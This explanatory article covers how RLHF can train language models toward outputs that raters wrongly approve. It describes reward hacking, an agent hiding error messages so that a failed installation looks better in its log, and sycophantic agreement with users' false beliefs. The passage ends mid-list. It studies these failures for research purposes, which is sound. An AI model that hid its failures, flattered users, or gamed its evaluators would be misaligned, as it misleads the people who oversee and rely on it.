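# How training on human approval can reward answers that look correct but are wrong

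## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model that predicts text well does not necessarily give good answers, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. But people can compare two answers and choose the one they think is better. RLHF turns many of these choices into a numerical reward and trains the model to earn more of it. The reward therefore depends on what people believe about an output, and those beliefs can be wrong.

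In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters (people who judge a system's outputs) could not tell the difference in depth on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge. Training strengthened whatever behaviour earned approval, including placing the hand in front of the object, so the result can be explained without any intent to deceive.

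The raters in this line of work had little information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. For the simulated walking and swimming robots, the instructions in the paper's appendix included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This rule is sensible for getting consistent ratings, but it also means that nothing outside the clip affects the reward.

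### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI researchers later applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it for story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) improved the summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to build InstructGPT, a general assistant. The procedure has four steps.

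Developers first sample several outputs for the same prompt from a starting model, usually a pretrained model that they have already trained on example answers written by people.

Next, raters compare the outputs. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so a rater can produce a lot of data from one careful reading of a prompt. Raters compare outputs instead of scoring them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even so, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

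In the third step the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how a rater would score an output. It is typically a copy of the language model, altered so that it puts out a single number instead of text. To connect that number with the raters' choices, the developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

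Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs.

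The formula allows for raters' mistakes, but only random ones. It assumes that a rater sometimes picks the worse output, and does so less often as the gap between the two outputs' scores widens. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however wide the gap is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by a noise scale. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the confident answer gets the higher score, and more comparisons only reinforce that ranking.

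The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$. The starting model is $\pi_0$, and $D$ is the set of training prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the outputs the policy produces for them. The logarithm measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is zero for an output that is as probable as before, and about 2.3 for one that has become ten times as probable. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty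 on that divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it holds the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training. How tightly it holds depends on $\beta$. For a fixed reward function, Ziegler and colleagues write the best possible policy as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

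where $\propto$ means "proportional to". An output that scores one point above a rival gains on it by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value they used for news summaries. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the direction is plain. The expression for the objective contains no term for correctness, either. A correct output gains only in so far as the reward model scores it higher.

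Aouad and colleagues instead maximise the reward while keeping the divergence below a limit $K$. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the same kind of human judgments without a separate reward model, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

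### Three rewards, and two ways to exploit them

It is easy to speak of "the reward" as if there were one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three:

- $R^*$ is what the developers want, for instance that the answer is correct. Establishing it may take several experts working without a time limit.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict that people give in practice, usually one person in a hurry.
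- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic stand-in that the training run uses, usually the score of a reward model.

Training optimizes only $R^{\text{train}}$. It can go wrong because $R^{\text{train}}$ differs from $R^{\text{human}}$, or because $R^{\text{human}}$ differs from $R^*$. These two failures look quite different to the developer.

When a policy exploits the reward model, its score rises but people dislike the result. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training a range of policies against an early reward model, some lightly and some very hard. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, labelers preferred them less often, while the preference predicted by the reward model did not fall. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.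 A developer who reads a few samples will notice this kind of failure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model to label the comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score rose and then fell. In their runs, the KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping early and did not improve the large model's score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of $K$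 or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so adding comparisons increases the gain only slowly.

Gao and colleagues call their large model "gold", as do Aouad and colleagues. The name can mislead, because the model only stands in for the raters. These experiments therefore measure the distance between $R^{\text{train}}$ and a simulated $R^{\text{human}}$. They include no raters who could be fooled and no separate check of correctness.

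In the other failure, rater exploitation, training raises approval through the raters' mistakes, and people accept the output. The robot hand is a clear example. A less clear one comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying because it is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. An untrained baseline that copies the first three sentences supports this suspicion. It beat the human-written summaries in 97% and 89% of comparisons, so raters preferred copying before any policy had adapted to that preference. The case is less clear because the copied summaries were mostly accurate (26 of 30 and 29 of 30 on the researchers'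 own check) and the instructions never told raters to penalise copying, so the raters' mistake, if they made one, was about what makes a summary good.

The distinction matters for the remedy. If the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, fresh ratings of its new outputs will expose the flaw, because people reject them. If the policy has found a flaw in the raters, fresh ratings confirm it. Ziegler and colleagues collected new ratings throughout training and got the copying anyway. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings trained it. What helped with the robot hand was a change in what raters could see. For the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues worked on the raters' side as well, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and continuous checks, until labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. (The researchers agreed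 with each other 73% of the time.)

The two failures can also occur together. A reward model trained on human ratings picks up the raters' weaknesses, and Wen and colleagues hypothesised that a policy that exploits those weaknesses in the reward model will also mislead people. They call the result U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended") and report seeing it in an experiment whose interpretation others dispute.

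All of this assumes that there is an $R^*$ that ratings can fail to match. Coyne separates three roles that raters may have: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Raters who supply evidence about whether a program works can be mistaken in the ordinary sense. It is much less clear what would count as a mistake when raters have the authority to settle how a system should treat a contested subject.

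### Counting the errors

Measuring rater exploitation requires gold labels. A gold label is the best available judgment of whether an output is correct, made independently of the raters being studied. As an invented example, suppose raters judge 100 outputs, 60 of which are correct according to the gold labels.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
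| Wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters judge correct or acceptable, here 72%. The rater error rate is the share of all outputs on which the raters and the gold label disagree. Raters rejected 6 correct outputs and approved 18 wrong ones, so this rate is 24%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct, which is 18 out of 40, or 45%. People often confuse this with the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 18 out of 72, or 25%. The 45% measures how convincing the model's mistakes are, while the 25% matters more to a user who relies on approved answers.

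The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a model is giving more correct answers or getting raters to approve more wrong ones. If the rate rises from 72% to 80%, either change could explain the eight extra approvals per 100 answers.

Published figures also depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct and counted only confidence above 50% as approval, so an undecided rater counted as rejecting the output. They computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer because the questions are the same, but it excludes every wrong answer to a question that the model got right only before or only after training.

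### Where the ratings come from

Developers pay annotators to evaluate outputs according to instructions. They can train annotators and check their work, but Ouyang and colleagues note that annotators did not write the prompts and may misjudge what the user wanted.

User feedback comes from people using the product. They might click a thumbs-up or vote on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Users know what they meant to ask, but Wen and colleagues point out that they are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend a minute or less on the judgment.

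A model grader is a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, often against written criteria. It differs from a reward model, which developers train on a set of human judgments. The 2024 work on methods without a reward model used GPT-4 as a model grader to measure results, but not for training.

A verifiable reward comes from a check such as a unit test (a small program that runs the code and compares its result with the expected one), a proof checker or a known answer. It doesn't depend on a rater's impression, but it measures only what the check tests. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average. Their training reward required passing only the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that their raters mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

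## Why training on approval keeps the errors raters miss

Raters who misjudge 18% of outputs may be good enough to train an accurate model, or they may leave it with errors that further training barely reduces, depending on which outputs they misjudge.

Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are correct and that raters have the same 18% chance of misjudging every output. They approve 82% of the correct outputs and 18% of the wrong ones. The developers discard the rejected outputs and retrain the model until it produces each kind of output in the same proportion as in the approved set. Accuracy rises from 60% to 87%, and a second round raises it to 97%. The false positive rate stays at 18% because all wrong outputs are equally likely to be approved.

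Comparisons work in much the same way. If raters flip their choice at random 20% of the time, an output that would have won 90% of its comparisons wins 74% of them. Any flip rate below 50% narrows the gaps between outputs but keeps them in the same order, and developers can measure a narrow gap if they collect enough comparisons.

Experiments with added noise are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. Up to a certain level of noise, reward models performed as well as before, though their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. They scored 80% when a quarter of the training labels were random, 76% when half were, 72% when three quarters were, and 53% when all were.

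*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, are noisy, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Developers therefore need more ratings on those prompts to get the same precision.

If 70% of raters instead prefer a certain kind of wrong answer to the right one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.85 points, however many comparisons the developers collect. Some shared mistakes are harmless, though. A rater who is equally generous to every answer doesn't change how the answers rank. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted ratings systematically, as miscalibrated raters would, and found almost no effect.

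The problem is errors tied to a feature that only some outputs have. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when a bias pushes in one direction within a class of prompts, a reward model will learn to give higher scores to the wording the bias favours. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels, compared random errors with errors that the strong model could easily imitate. It concluded that the structure of the errors, along with the accuracy of the labels, greatly affects what the strong model learns.

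### Filtering on approval, round by round

Now suppose raters still misjudge 18% of outputs, but misjudge some kinds more often than others. As before, 60% of outputs are correct, but 30% contain a visible error and 10% a hidden one. Raters approve 95% of the correct outputs, 20% of those with visible errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. Out of 100 outputs, they approve 57 correct ones, 6 with visible errors and 9 with hidden errors, so 79% of the 72 approved outputs are correct.

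| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Visible error | 30% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Hidden error | 10% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Approval rate | 72% | 88% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 62% | 81% |

The model has improved, and people who rely on approved answers are better off, because the share of those answers that are wrong falls from 21% to 15% and then to 13%. But raters now approve four out of five of the remaining mistakes, even though their judgment is no worse and no single error has become more convincing. Filtering has removed most of the errors that raters catch, so hidden errors make up 87% of all wrong outputs after two rounds, up from a quarter at the start. A rising false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned new ways to mislead people.

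Accuracy can also fall. Suppose raters approve only 80% of correct answers because some are hedged, but approve 98% of hidden errors because they sound confident. Raters still approve 20% of visible errors.

| Rounds of filtering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 39.5% | 68% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Approval rate | 64% | 77% | 82% | 84% | 87% |

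A round of filtering raises accuracy exactly when the approval rate for correct outputs exceeds the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. Raters approve 80% of correct outputs, so accuracy rises in the first two rounds, when the false positive rate is 39.5% and then 68%. In the third round the false positive rate reaches 89%, and accuracy falls. In the earlier example accuracy never falls, because raters approve 95% of correct outputs and a smaller share of either kind of error. Hidden errors eventually become rarer in that example, but their ratio to correct outputs falls by only about 5% a round, so halving it takes 13 rounds. The ratio of visible errors to correct outputs falls by 79% in a single round.

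In the long run the kind of output with the highest approval rate takes over, however rare it was at first. And the overall approval rate cannot fall along the way. If $\bar a$ is the average approval rate and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of approval across outputs, then

$$\bar a_{\text{next}} = \bar a + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a}$$

In the second example, a developer who watched only approval would see seven rounds of progress but end up with a less accurate model than the original.

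*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same drift in an image generator. The generator was repeatedly retrained on a curated selection of its own pictures from ten classes, and it produced more and more airplanes, the class the selection favored most.

The arithmetic is simplified in that it assumes retraining reproduces the approved proportions exactly and each kind of output keeps its approval rate. A real model generalises from the outputs it trains on. It might learn whatever made the correct answers correct and so make fewer hidden errors, or it might learn whatever made the errors hard to see. Finding out which happens requires measuring real models.

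### The same weighting in the RLHF objective

Few developers filter outputs for seven rounds, but the RLHF objective leads to the same kind of reweighting. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that a rater approves output $y$. Each round multiplies the output's probability by $a(y)$ and rescales, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, a(y)^k = \pi_0(y)\, e^{k \log a(y)}$$

This is the best policy under the RLHF objective, $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ up to rescaling, if the reward is $\log a(y)$ and $1/\beta$ equals $k$. A penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ then corresponds to ten rounds, after which accuracy in the second example is 44%. In real training, the direction of the change is the same as long as outputs that raters approve more often get higher scores, but the exact figures differ because reward models fitted to comparisons do not output the logarithm of an approval rate.

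Korbak and Perez (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that optimizing the KL-penalized objective amounts to updating the starting model on the evidence that the reward supplies. Filtering performs this update exactly. One round gives the probability of each output given that a rater approved it, and $k$ rounds give its probability given that $k$ independent raters did. If raters approve hidden errors more often than correct answers, each further approval makes a hidden error more likely relative to a correct answer.

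Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition for any feature $F$ that an output may have. On a given prompt, the optimal policy changes the frequency of the feature by

$$P_{\text{opt}}(F) - P_0(F) = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\left(m_F - m_{\text{not }F}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the starting model's outputs that have the feature, $m_F$ and $m_{\text{not }F}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs with and without it, and $Z$ is the average over all outputs. The feature spreads when $m_F > m_{\text{not }F}$, which is the filtering condition with exponential weights in place of approval rates. High rewards dominate an average of exponentials, so as $\beta$ shrinks, a few very high-scoring outputs can reverse the sign of $m_F - m_{\text{not }F}$. Light training (large $\beta$) can therefore reduce a fault that heavier training (small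 $\beta$) increases. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a given difference in weights has little effect when the starting model rarely shows the feature.

They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a language model's answers. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The test covers the step from reward to behaviour, but not how the public reward models came to favour agreement, though the paper's theory traces such a tilt to raters' preferences.

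None of these formulas includes what the model knows or intends, so an accidental error that raters miss gains the same probability as a deliberate deception with the same approval rate. Hidden errors can therefore become more common in a model that has no intent to deceive, and their spread alone is not evidence of that intent.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The examples above assume the approval rates. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead derives raters' mistakes from the fact that raters often see only part of what a system did. For example, a user may rate an assistant's result without looking at the commands it ran or the web pages it read.

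In their model, an agent's work is a sequence of states $s$ with a true value $G(s)$, called its return. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which sequence $s'$ took place. The rater then values the work at its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

A policy's true performance $J$ is the average of $G$ over everything it does, and its apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the same average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF assumes the rater sees everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, so it trains the policy to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

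In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts one more point. If the installation succeeds half the time, a rater who sees a log that mentions only the drivers thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install CUDA (total return 1) and that it hid a failure (total return −5). The rater therefore values the log at the average of the two, −2.

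| | Errors logged: true return | Errors logged: apparent return | Errors hidden: true return | Errors hidden: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Installation fails | −4 | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

In this example, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, even though the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. The rater scores an openly logged failure at −4, and scores a silent log higher than that unless they think the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6 (about 83%).

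Making raters more suspicious does not always fix the problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging has an average return of −2.5, both in truth and in the rater's estimate, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt it. The agent does so because a visible failure looks better to the rater than silence. With a less suspicious rater, RLHF again trains the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

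The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$. Each is zero if there is no excess. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent performance.
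- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true performance. It pays too much to show the rater that things are going well.

The central theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best is not truly among the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals its apparent value minus its true value, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

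### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent performance. It also assumes a single rater with fixed values, who computes expected returns and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also construct a case in which no pattern of choices by the rater would lead RLHF to the best policy, because two different outcomes look identical.

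The assumption about learning could be wrong in the other direction. A real reward model has limited data and generalises in its own way, so it might learn something closer to the true return than the ratings imply. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that weak-to-strong generalization relies on this possibility. The theorem does not rule it out or make it likely.

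The result also applies only when training has picked a worse policy that looks better. It does not show that raters' partial view always leads training to pick such a policy. If raters knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would not arise. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which raters overrate a policy that is still the best available.

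The theorem does not quantify the harm. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as an inequality in which the chosen policy's extra overrating must be at least as large as the true return lost by choosing it. In the CUDA example, the extra overrating is 1.5 points and the loss is 0.5. The supporting experiments used small simulated environments and a computed rater, with no people or language models, so they confirm the mathematics but don't estimate how common either failure is. The definition of "deceptive" requires only that the policy raises overestimation and looks better as a result, and does not require intent.

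One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. The algorithm found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The algorithm therefore cannot infer a separate value for each setting from the ratings, and it may keep favouring concealing errors. Li and colleagues add that someone has to specify the rater's beliefs by hand, which does not carry over to open-ended work in natural language.

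Seeing everything the assistant did would not remove every hidden error either. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the return in this model stops accumulating when the interaction ends. A user with full visibility may still mispredict how well the assistant's advice will turn out.

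## Features other than correctness that raters reward

The filtering examples above were based on the assumption that raters approve some wrong answers because they sound confident. Researchers have tested this assumption on real raters, and have also measured the effects of length, formatting, citations and agreement with the user. A feature can raise approval of right and wrong answers alike, or it can make raters less likely to notice an error. Researchers need gold labels to tell these effects apart, and large collections of votes usually lack them.

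### Assertive tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors affect a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some taken from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered it much less.

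The team also included outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe a similar habit in evaluators who scored chatbots' answers over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and they relied more on fluency and plausible-looking citations as the tasks became denser. The scoring form also changed each round, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

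In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 outputs from five models by adding an instruction that the crowdworkers could not see. The models were told to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex technical language, or to use short, simple words. The crowdworkers who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then labelled 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

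| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers judged assertive outputs the most accurate and cautious outputs the least, while the researchers ranked cautious outputs first and assertive ones close to last. The two groups' labels differed by about 5 percentage points for cautious outputs and 22 for assertive ones. Misstatements of the prompt followed the same pattern, with differences of 6 and 17 points. An assertive tone pleased the crowdworkers and was also associated with errors they failed to report, even though their instructions told them to look facts up.

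The researchers had only about 60 outputs per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 outputs, too few to establish that assertive outputs contained more errors. If they did, one reason may be that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The table compares overall rates and doesn't show which individual errors the crowdworkers missed, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

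The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in outputs written in complex language as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Complex language therefore doesn't seem to have hidden factual errors from the crowdworkers. It may have hidden repetition, which the researchers found in 15% of complex outputs and the crowdworkers in 3%.

Across all the outputs, ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could be because assertiveness raises the quality rating or because good answers seem more assertive. The hidden instructions give some evidence that assertiveness raises the rating, since cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings and assertive ones got slightly higher ratings than the baseline. The models are now three years old, but the main result is about the people who rated them, and there is no obvious reason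 why people would be less influenced by assertiveness now.

### Length and formatting

Much larger datasets come from user votes on sites such as Chatbot Arena. In August 2024 the group behind that site published an analysis of how style affects the votes, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

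Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score difference into a probability. For each style feature $k$, such as length, $z_k$ is answer $A$'s amount minus answer $B$'s, divided by their total and then normalised. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore small between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but large between answers of 40 and 20. The weight $\gamma_k$ is the feature's effect on votes when the models' strengths and the other features are held fixed.

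Arena's team repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and emotional tone added, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

| Feature | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |

In LMSYS's analysis, if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one normalised unit longer has a 56% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one normalised unit in lists has a 51% chance. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

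These small advantages add up over many votes. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In the 2025 analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the second result to users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

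Users also prefer longer answers on other sites and with newer models. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought. If so, they were rewarding something that isn't in the answer, though slower models may also be better in ways the analysis did not capture.

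How much people prefer longer answers depends on what they are asking. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. The weight on length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 when users were looking up a fact. This looks more like a sensible preference for detail where it helps than a general bias toward long answers.

It is much less clear whether length and formatting hide errors. These analyses are all observational, and none compares votes with gold labels. LMSYS points out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The most suggestive figures come from a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues. It found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, apparently because of their wordy, chatty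 style. These figures don't establish how often the preferred answer was wrong.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in human ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, which was more authoritative and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula like Arena's, but with only these features, and it predicted 71.3% of the human choices in a set they had held back. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what that model had learned.

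No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, though authoritativeness had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, so raters reward both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong. One weakness is that GPT-4 labeled which answer was more truthful, and its labels may be wrong.

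Training can magnify a six-point advantage. An answer that wins 56% of comparisons with an equally good rival has a reward lead of 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the RLHF objective makes that answer 11 times as likely, relative to the rival, as it was before training.

The same researchers also tested directly whether people and reward models prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user. They assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty according to how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. In every prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of answer:

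- a bare correction, written by a person
- a correction that also explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user, which the researchers made as convincing as they could by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest

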